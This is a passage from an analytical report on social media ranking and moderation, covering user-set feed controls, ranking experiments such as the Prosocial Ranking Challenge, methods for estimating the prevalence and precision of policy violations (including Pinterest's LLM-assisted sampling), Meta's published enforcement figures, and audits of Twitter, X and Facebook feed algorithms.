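In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who changed one slider correctly identified their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed and were right half the time, the second group recognised their feed in only about a quarter of the comparisons. People who can't see what a slider does have little practical choice, even if the software follows their settings exactly.

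Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that the order of posts in people's chosen feeds had almost no correlation with X's order. They conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation is weak evidence for this, because alphabetical order would probably have a low correlation with X's order too. Better evidence is that X's usual feed was strongest on pleasure and novelty, while people's own settings particularly increased values concerning other people's welfare, such as caring and equality.

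### Filters for harmful posts

Some controls deal with harm more directly by letting users filter other people's posts by their content. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls these settings personal content moderation. They include lists of muted words, on-off switches for "toxic" posts and sliders for how many of those posts to allow. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter had each introduced some of these by 2023. The paper cites a survey of 983 American adults in which 52% preferred a personal setting to a platform-wide default for handling hate speech.

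Such controls divided people in 2021, when Intel presented Bleep, a filter for voice chat in video games. Players could use sliders to choose how much misogyny or aggression they wanted to hear. One article criticized the idea of treating racism as a game setting, and another critic asked why the targets of abuse should have to do the filtering. A trans player welcomed a tool that would save her from muting people one by one.

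Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users as they tried four kinds of control on a simulated feed. Many were reluctant to filter strictly because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out, even when the posts might be offensive. They also wanted clearer definitions, examples of what each setting would hide, and controls that allowed for cultural context. A slider labelled "toxicity" leaves the dispute about what is toxic unresolved, because users choose only the threshold and whoever trained the classifier sets the definition.

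### Harm to people who aren't looking

A personal filter hides posts only from the person using it. If a member of the religious minority filters out posts blaming them for the flood, their neighbours may still read those posts and believe them. The people with the most reason to use the filter therefore can't use it to keep such posts from the readers they most fear.

Filters could even weaken enforcement that depends on user reports, as Meta's now does for less severe violations. If the targets of abuse all used strict filters, reports might fall while the abuse continued.

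Defenders of personal controls can reply that these settings don't have to replace the platform's rules. A platform can remove threats and private addresses for everyone and let people choose how many insults they see. People can then see fewer of the posts that the platform allows, such as the insults that Meta has permitted since January 2025. But people who disagree about harm to others will still disagree about what to remove for everyone.

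Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's settings can move their feed away from what most people see, so that nobody can completely mute an opposing value. They also suggest using bridging to add posts that express other values but that many people still appreciate. Both measures would make feeds less isolated, but users would lose some of the choice the settings were meant to provide. Neither measure would stop a false accusation from reaching people who want to believe it.

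### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues compared several of these ideas in one field experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. They recruited American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. The sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The team randomly assigned 2,729 of them to keep their normal feeds and the rest to one of five new rankings, which applied on all three platforms.

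The organisers chose two of the rankings themselves, both based on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped fund those two groups. An expert panel chose the other three through a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Here "bridging" describes how a post is written, not who approves of it.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
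- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both an average Democrat and an average Republican to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of a user's daily posts.

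The team dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and a classifier for profanity because it flagged too many constructive posts. The model that predicted Democrats' and Republicans' approval was never systematically checked against real people's opinions.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The index combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. Across all five groups, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with normal feeds. The gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change would reverse around two and a half years of growth.

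The effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't strong. The fall in the index was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the fall in the thermometer gap alone was not. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, so chance alone could make one of them look significant. The index fell in all five groups, but all were compared with the same control group, so the five results are not independent.

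The table gives the separate results. An asterisk marks differences from normal feeds that were significant at the 5% level. "Experience" combines questions about whether people had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen content they thought was bad for the world. Lower values are worse.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
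|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation, and it reduced time spent on X. It used a language model's prediction of what two average partisans would approve of instead of real approval, so the result doesn't show that agreement across groups fails as a principle. The two rankings with a significant effect had little in common, since one demoted hostile posts and the other added news. Demoting toxic posts seemed to help, but the difference between the two Jigsaw rankings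 was too small to rule out chance.

For the five rankings together, Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, 0.20 fewer on Reddit and 0.32 more on X. These figures match the paper's results for the two Jigsaw rankings alone to about three decimal places, so they may not cover all five. A simple average of the five separate results gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and an increase of about 0.13 on X.

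Platforms can't assume that every change of this kind reduces engagement. With the second Jigsaw ranking, people spent about half a minute more a day on X, compared with an average of three minutes. The effect also differed between platforms, so a result from X doesn't reliably predict what would happen on Facebook.

People's reported experiences got worse by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers don't know why. News may be upsetting, people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs, and the stereotype ranking removed posts that some people may have valued. General trust in other people rose slightly. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about that party's support for it.

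About half of the estimated fall in polarisation came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the rest from people feeling warmer towards the other. Someone who wants less blind loyalty would count both changes as improvements, but a campaigner who depends on solidarity within a party might count the cooler feelings as a loss, even if the ranking worked as its designers intended.

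The results may understate what a platform could achieve. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and it didn't affect what other people posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because politicians and publishers would tailor their posts to it. Those posts might become more constructive, as the researchers hope, or politicians and publishers might learn to make hostile posts sound compassionate enough to score well on the classifier.

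## Checking enforcement against the written policy: prevalence and precision

A platform can audit its moderation by checking whether its systems enforced the written policy or whether users and society ended up better off. Enforcement is easier to check because the policy defines the right decision. People who disagree about whether a policy is too strict or too lax can still agree on how often the platform failed to apply it. Platforms mostly publish enforcement figures, particularly prevalence (the share of all views that went to violating posts) and precision (the share of removals that were correct).

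### Estimating prevalence from a sample

For one policy on one day,

prevalence = Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ

where *C*ⱼ is the number of views of post *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if the post violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If a violating post gets 20 of the day's 10,000 views, prevalence is 0.2%. Twenty violating posts with one view each would give the same result, and a violating post that nobody sees adds nothing.

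Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the company counts views to measure how much violating posts affect people. This assumes that a post's impact is proportional to its views. Meta leaves out private messages and some less-visited parts of its apps. For rare violations such as terrorist propaganda, it often finds too few examples for an estimate and publishes only an upper limit.

A simple random sample is an inefficient way to estimate prevalence. If one view in 1,000 goes to a violating post, a sample of 10,000 views will contain about ten violations, too few to tell whether prevalence has risen by a fifth. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a better method, which the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year:

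1. Pinterest's safety classifiers give each post that people viewed that day a risk score, *s*.
2. The system draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant gives even the safest posts some chance.
3. A language model that can also read images receives the policy and labels each sampled post.
4. The system divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection, which corrects for having deliberately picked too many risky posts.
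5. Staff compare the model's labels with a gold set, which consists of posts that policy experts have labelled, and with human labels on a random part of each day's sample.

Dividing a post's views by (views × *s*) leaves 1/*s*, so if the small constant is ignored the estimate is

prevalence ≈ (sum of 1/*s* for violating posts in the sample) / (sum of 1/*s* for all posts in the sample)

Suppose 90% of views go to low-risk posts with a score of 0.1 and 10% to high-risk posts with a score of 0.9. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 500 of each. If the model finds 50 violations among the high-risk posts and one among the low-risk posts, 5.1% of the sample violates the policy. But each low-risk post counts for 10 in the formula and each high-risk post for only 1.11, so estimated prevalence is about 1.2%.

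Using classifier scores to pick the sample can still account for violations the classifier misses, because low-scoring posts can enter the sample and count for more when they do. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. On Pinterest, weighting the sampling by risk increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

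Language models cut the cost of labelling by more than 90%. Pinterest used to measure prevalence monthly or quarterly, but it can now typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. It keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but not the results.

The choice of model affects the result. On one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer did, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 points fewer. Switching between them could change measured prevalence even if nothing on the platform had changed, so Pinterest tests every model update against the gold set. A majority vote of three model calls came close to a single reviewer, with an F1 score 1.8 points lower on the same policy and 0.6 points lower on another. A majority vote of three human reviewers did better than both the single reviewer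 and the model vote.

### Correcting for labelling mistakes

When violations are rare, a very accurate labeller can still badly misestimate prevalence. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed posts. Of a million views, 1,000 go to violating posts, and the labeller catches 900 of them. The other 999,000 go to allowed posts, and it wrongly flags 999. Measured prevalence is therefore 1,899 in a million, or 0.19%, which is almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the apparent violations are mistakes.

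If *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* its false positive rate, then

measured prevalence = *r* × true prevalence + *f* × (1 − true prevalence)

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The second line, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, recovers the correct answer:

(0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.001

The correction depends on knowing *f* precisely. If reviewers check 10,000 allowed posts and find that the model wrongly flagged ten, the best estimate of *f* is 0.1%, but the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18% by chance. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.16%. Pinterest therefore includes many allowed posts in its checks. It normally uses the uncorrected figure, and applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence or when the model's bias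 is large enough to look like a real change in prevalence.

Labelling mistakes can also make trends misleading:

| | True prevalence | False positive rate | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.190% |
| People see half as many violations | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.145% |
| The labeller wrongly flags half as many posts | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.140% |

The published prevalence figure improves by nearly the same amount whether a platform halves the violating content users see or retrains the labeller. Only a separate check of the labeller can show which change caused the improvement.

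For contested harm, it may also be unclear what counts as a labelling mistake. Dobi and colleagues write that the posts their model wrongly flags are rarely harmless. Most are borderline posts that policy experts have judged to be just within the policy. If the experts had read the policy more broadly and counted the 999 wrongly flagged views in the example as violations, true prevalence would have been about 0.2% for the same posts on the same day. The formula corrects a labeller's departures from the experts' reading, but it doesn't measure whether other informed people would read the policy the same way.

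### Meta's figures since January 2025

Meta rewrote its hate speech policy in January 2025 and raised its removal thresholds in the United States to reduce mistakes. It has since described the prevalence of violating content as consistent in most areas. Violent and graphic content on Facebook has been one of the exceptions:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
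| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reduce mistakes (Q2), then largely reviewer training and new review procedures (Q3) |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but exposure to this content may not have tripled. Meta says the third-quarter change in training and procedures affected how reviewers label the samples, so figures from before and after that quarter come from different ways of labelling. Meta's word "largely" leaves unclear how much of the rise came from each cause. Meta could measure this by having reviewers label the same sample under both the old and new procedures.

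The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram has changed for similar reasons. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta said that prevalence only "appeared to increase" because measurement had improved, and that views of such content hadn't risen. In the fourth quarter, measured prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta again attributed the change to reviewer training and review procedures. If the newer labels are more accurate, the third-quarter figure was about a third too low.

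A fall in prevalence can be equally hard to interpret. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had said in March 2026 that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so some of the fall may come from the change in measurement. If similar models are used for enforcement and measurement, they may also miss the same violating posts, which would then stay up without counting towards prevalence.

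Meta measures precision by having people label samples of the posts it removed. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's improvement looks substantial, but whether Facebook has improved since December 2024 is less clear. Meta estimated then that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes. That estimate excluded large-scale spam attacks, while Meta's *Precision* (2025) says only that the current measure covers most enforcement actions.

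Meta also reported that by the second quarter of 2025 it had cut the number of mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. The number of mistakes is

wrongful removals = removals × (1 − precision)

so it falls if a platform simply removes less. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), Facebook's spam removals dropped from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next. Removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Halving removals would halve mistakes even if precision stayed the same. These removal figures aren't specific to the United States, so they can't show how much of Meta's improvement there came from removing less.

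Spam also affects the overall precision figure. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts each quarter but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose a platform removes 300 million spam posts with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision. Its overall precision is 91%, even though two in five removals for violence are wrong. Meta therefore measures precision separately for each type of violation when it estimates the number of mistakes. But someone whose political post Meta removed for incitement can't learn from the averages it highlights how often that kind of removal is wrong.

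### Easy cases and narrower rules

A platform can increase its precision by removing only obvious violations. Raising the threshold for removal might move precision from 87.5% to 95%, for example, but leave hundreds more violations up. Precision doesn't account for these missed violations because it is calculated only from posts the platform removed.

The share of content that a platform finds before any user complains has the same weakness. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in one quarter and had found 99.9% of them proactively. That percentage doesn't include fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

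Unlike precision, prevalence includes missed violations, so it is a useful check on precision. If mistakes fall and prevalence stays level, as Meta reported for most areas in early 2025, the platform seems to have become more accurate without exposing people to more harm. However, Meta reported the fall in mistakes for the United States and prevalence for the whole world. If American users accounted for a tenth of all views, a 50% rise in prevalence among them would raise the global figure by only about 5%, for example from 0.060% to 0.063%. Meta rounds these figures to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, so a rise that small could easily go unnoticed.

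Changing the policy can also lower prevalence. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 views go to posts that insult a religious or sexual minority, and the policy bans all of them. Prevalence is 0.20%. If the platform then permits insults that account for 12 of those 20 views, prevalence falls to 0.08%, although users see the same posts as before. Precision needn't fall, provided the system stops removing the posts that are now allowed. The platform can separate the effect of the policy change from changes in what users see by labelling the same sample under both the old and the new policy. Pinterest similarly relabels older samples periodically when it changes a policy, so that the figures remain comparable.

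A platform can't count violations without a rule that defines them. Meta told the same committee that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation the way it does for content that violates its standards. It pointed instead to the fake accounts and covert influence networks it had removed. Those removals may reduce false claims, but they don't measure how many false claims people saw.

Prevalence may also miss a sharp rise in abuse of a small group. The Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta's changes of January 2025. According to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*, abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) adds that violent threats quadrupled and targeted members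 of both parties. Meta still bans threats, so its narrower hate speech policy can't explain that part of the rise.

The study doesn't establish that Meta's changes caused the increase. A presidential inauguration fell in the same month, and people may have become angrier with Congress or commented more. The study also counted comments, not views. But the rise is compatible with Meta's stable global figures, since 54,000 extra comments in half a year would barely change an average over all the views on Facebook, even though they may matter a great deal to 100 politicians and their staff.

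### Languages with higher error rates

A global average can hide a language in which enforcement mostly fails. The best-known example, now dated, is the leaked Facebook figure of 77% for Arabic posts wrongly treated as terrorist content. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (Kayyali, York and McSherry, 2026) attributes the mistakes to algorithms, while MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributes them to moderators, who sometimes relied on Google Translate and struggled with Arabic's 30 or so dialects.

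These accounts also leave unclear what the 77% is a share of. If Facebook had flagged 77% of all inoffensive Arabic posts, most of its Arabic content would have been at risk of removal. More plausibly, 77% of the posts flagged as terrorist content were inoffensive, which means a precision of 23%. If 5% of a platform's removals had that precision and the other 95% had a precision of 92%, the platform could still report an overall precision of about 89%.

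Platforms can estimate prevalence separately for different groups of users. Pinterest breaks down each sampled post's views by country, part of the site and age of the post, so it can estimate prevalence for each from a single sample. But the labeller may be less accurate in some languages. Suppose true prevalence is 0.1% in both English and Amharic and recall is 90% in both, but the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed English posts and 0.5% of allowed Amharic ones. Measured prevalence will be 0.19% in English and 0.59% in Amharic. An auditor might conclude that Amharic speakers see three times as many violations, and the platform might respond by removing more of their posts. To avoid this, the platform needs enough expert labels in each language to estimate the error rates separately. Meta samples several languages to estimate prevalence, but says it enforces its rules in many more.

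A difference in removal rates is weaker evidence of unfairness than a difference in error rates. The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's conduct during the May 2021 violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and found that Meta had deleted Arabic content about the violence at a far higher rate than Hebrew content (The Intercept, 2022). Meta said that publishing its response was not an admission that the findings were correct. The higher rate could mean that Meta made more mistakes in Arabic, that it missed more violations in Hebrew, or that a larger share of the Arabic posts broke its rules. Distinguishing these explanations requires labelled samples, in both languages, of the posts Meta deleted and the posts it left up.

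### When a neutral rule sanctions one side more

A 2024 paper in *Nature* studied the same problem in American politics. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that the researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 election. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

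The researchers then looked at which news sites each group had linked to in the month before the election. They had fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and also used ratings from politically balanced panels of ordinary people in case the fact-checkers were biased. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The difference remained when only Republicans did the rating, according to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*. A rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore have sanctioned the Trump group more often, even if its enforcers had known nothing about anyone's politics.

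Suppose 200 of every 1,000 accounts in Group A break a rule, compared with 50 of every 1,000 in Group B. In both groups, the system suspends 80% of accounts that break the rule and 2% of those that don't.

| Per 1,000 accounts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that break the rule | 200 | 50 |
| Correct suspensions | 160 | 40 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 16 | 19 |
| All suspensions | 176 | 59 |
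| Wrongful share of suspensions | 9% | 32% |

The platform suspends Group A's members three times as often as Group B's, and almost a third of Group B's suspensions are mistakes, compared with 9% of Group A's. Each group can therefore complain about its treatment, but neither difference is evidence that the system applies the rule unequally. To test for that bias, an auditor should compare, for each group, how often the system catches rule-breakers and how often it suspends people who broke no rule.

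The *Nature* study could not directly check Twitter's suspensions against its written rules. It used links to low-quality sites as a proxy for breaking the rules, and Twitter may have suspended some people for other reasons. MIT Sloan's announcement says at one point that the difference in suspensions shouldn't be attributed to bias, but it also says that the analysis doesn't rule bias out. The second statement is more accurate, because the study shows that unequal suspension rates aren't enough to prove bias but doesn't show that Twitter was neutral.

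A later study, by two of the same researchers and a third, involved no professional fact-checkers. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes that volunteers had proposed for X's Community Notes between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. X publishes a note only if it wins agreement across viewpoints, and 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts did so, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many published notes as Democrats' posts, although Democrats appeared to post more on X.

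The gap widened when notes required agreement from both sides, but it should have narrowed if it existed only because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the volunteers. Its size depends on how the researchers identified a user's party, and two simpler methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Notes on divisive subjects also seldom win agreement from both sides, so the data can't show which party posts more of the misleading claims that only one side recognises as misleading. Still, the result is evidence against the argument that professional fact-checkers' bias explains the whole difference, and it suggests that replacing them with volunteers, as Meta has done in the United States, won't make sanctions equal.

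Neither study can show whether a platform should penalise misleading news at all. A conservative could accept that the ratings were fair and that Twitter applied its rules evenly, and still object that Twitter chose to police a kind of post that conservatives share more often. Auditing enforcement can't resolve that objection, because auditors take the policy as given.

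## Testing rankings against the outcomes they were meant to produce

A ranking can meet its objective without producing the intended outcome, as happened with Nextdoor's filter for offensive posts. To check for this, an auditor has to compare what happened under one ranking with what would have happened under another. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time, so the auditor needs a substitute for the unobserved outcome, such as a second feed or a randomly chosen control group.

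### What each kind of test can establish

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What a ranking shows to accounts with known interests | No real person reads the feed |
| Donated data | What real people saw and did | Donors are volunteers, and what they saw may not have caused what they did |
| Browser extension that reorders a feed | How a new ranking affects the people who use it | It misses phones and doesn't change what anyone else sees |
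| Experiment run with the platform | How a change to the real system affects a large random sample | Researchers depend on the platform for data and for knowing what else it changed |

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used test accounts on X to compare each account's algorithmic "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. This separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the account follows. The algorithmic feed had 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content. The effects differed greatly between groups. For left-leaning users, the algorithm increased right-leaning content by more than 22%, while for right-leaning users it reduced left-leaning content by 17%. An audit like this can show that X's ranking favours toxic posts, but not whether those posts make users angrier or cause them to leave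 the platform.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used data donated by real people, who were paid to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two X feeds, and to upload the file. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey ran the extension at that stage, and people willing to share their feeds may not be typical.

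If an extension also changes the feed, researchers can measure how the change affects people, as long as those people stay in the study. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but Stray and colleagues received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. They found no sign that people dropped out more under some rankings than others, which would have biased the comparison. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports an experiment in which X users spent a week with each timeline, and found that their attitudes changed much less than the content of their feeds.

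Platforms can run much larger tests. Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed for years as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Researchers who want more control than existing platforms allow can build their own, according to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), but a purpose-built platform reproduces only some parts of a real one.

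### An audit of Twitter's timeline

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

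The table shows the average difference between the engagement-based and chronological timelines, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
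| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, but all their significant results remained significant after a strict correction for this. They also had GPT-4 judge the tweets, in case readers' own politics had distorted their view of an author's tone, and the results were in the same direction. The algorithm made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to reduce those three negative emotions, since platforms want people to come back.

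Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one, so it was meeting its objective. It was also slightly better at choosing tweets that people said they wanted, but for political tweets it was worse than chronological order. Anyone who defends engagement as a measure of what users want would have to explain why it fails for political tweets.

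The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether people's opinions of the other side changed for more than a moment. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. X has since replaced the algorithm, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*, so the figures from 2023 don't apply to the current ranking. Auditors would have to repeat the test to find out whether the current ranking does better.

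### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see them, then kept the ten highest-scoring of each reader's roughly twenty tweets. The resulting timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one.

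Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. For example, if an engagement-based feed contains two posts attacking each party and a reader rejects the two that attack their own, the number of hostile posts halves, but both remaining posts attack the other party. The simulated timeline also contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, so ranking by stated preferences may reinforce what people already believe. The simulated timeline didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based timeline.

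This drawback may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them for engagement, and readers may have had few polite tweets from the other side to pick. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity, they greatly reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might do better still, but nobody has shown this with stated preferences alone.

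For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in late 2024 to learn how young adults explain the difference between what they want and what they click on. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources considered unreliable by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They blamed feeds that prioritize engagement over quality.

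The researchers then asked the participants to design a news feed for an invented person, partly so that they would feel less pressure to look good. The participants prioritised values such as accuracy and diversity, but also kept some posts because they were entertaining or relevant to that person. They rated these feeds as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds' sources were also more reliable.

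People may be more high-minded when choosing for someone else, though, and may tend to like a feed they have just made. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between stated and revealed preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is. It does suggest that people can say which values they would trade against engagement, which is more useful for writing an objective than a yes-or-no answer about a single post.

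### The experiments with Meta in 2020

Neither of these studies tested whether a different feed changes people's attitudes over time. Academics working with Meta tested this during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users from the default feed to a chronological one for three months. The experiment included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

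People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Another of the experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

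These large, carefully planned experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months during an election has little effect on that person's politics. They are weaker evidence about what Facebook's ordinary algorithm does, because Meta changed the algorithm while the experiments were running.

Guess and colleagues reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using separate data from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. Some of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from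 emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

A rough calculation indicates the size of the effect. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 77.8 without them (59.1 / 0.76), or 22% below the chronological feed. But the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and the fall began on 3 November. Applying the 24% only to the days after the election puts the algorithmic figure without the changes about 32% below the chronological feed.

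By this estimate, the ordinary algorithm still showed a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the gap was narrower than the published one. The estimate is approximate because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge in election rumours may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

The dispute then turned to how the collaboration had worked. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected the accusation that the research had let Meta control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answered that relying on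 a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

Both sides may be partly right. Researchers can be fully independent in their analysis and still misdescribe the control condition, because they don't know, or don't report, what the platform changed. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms the way Guess and colleagues registered their study plans in advance. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently, so that a company can't quietly improve its feed while outsiders are studying it. They don't show that Meta made its changes because it was being studied.

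### Switching X's algorithm on and off

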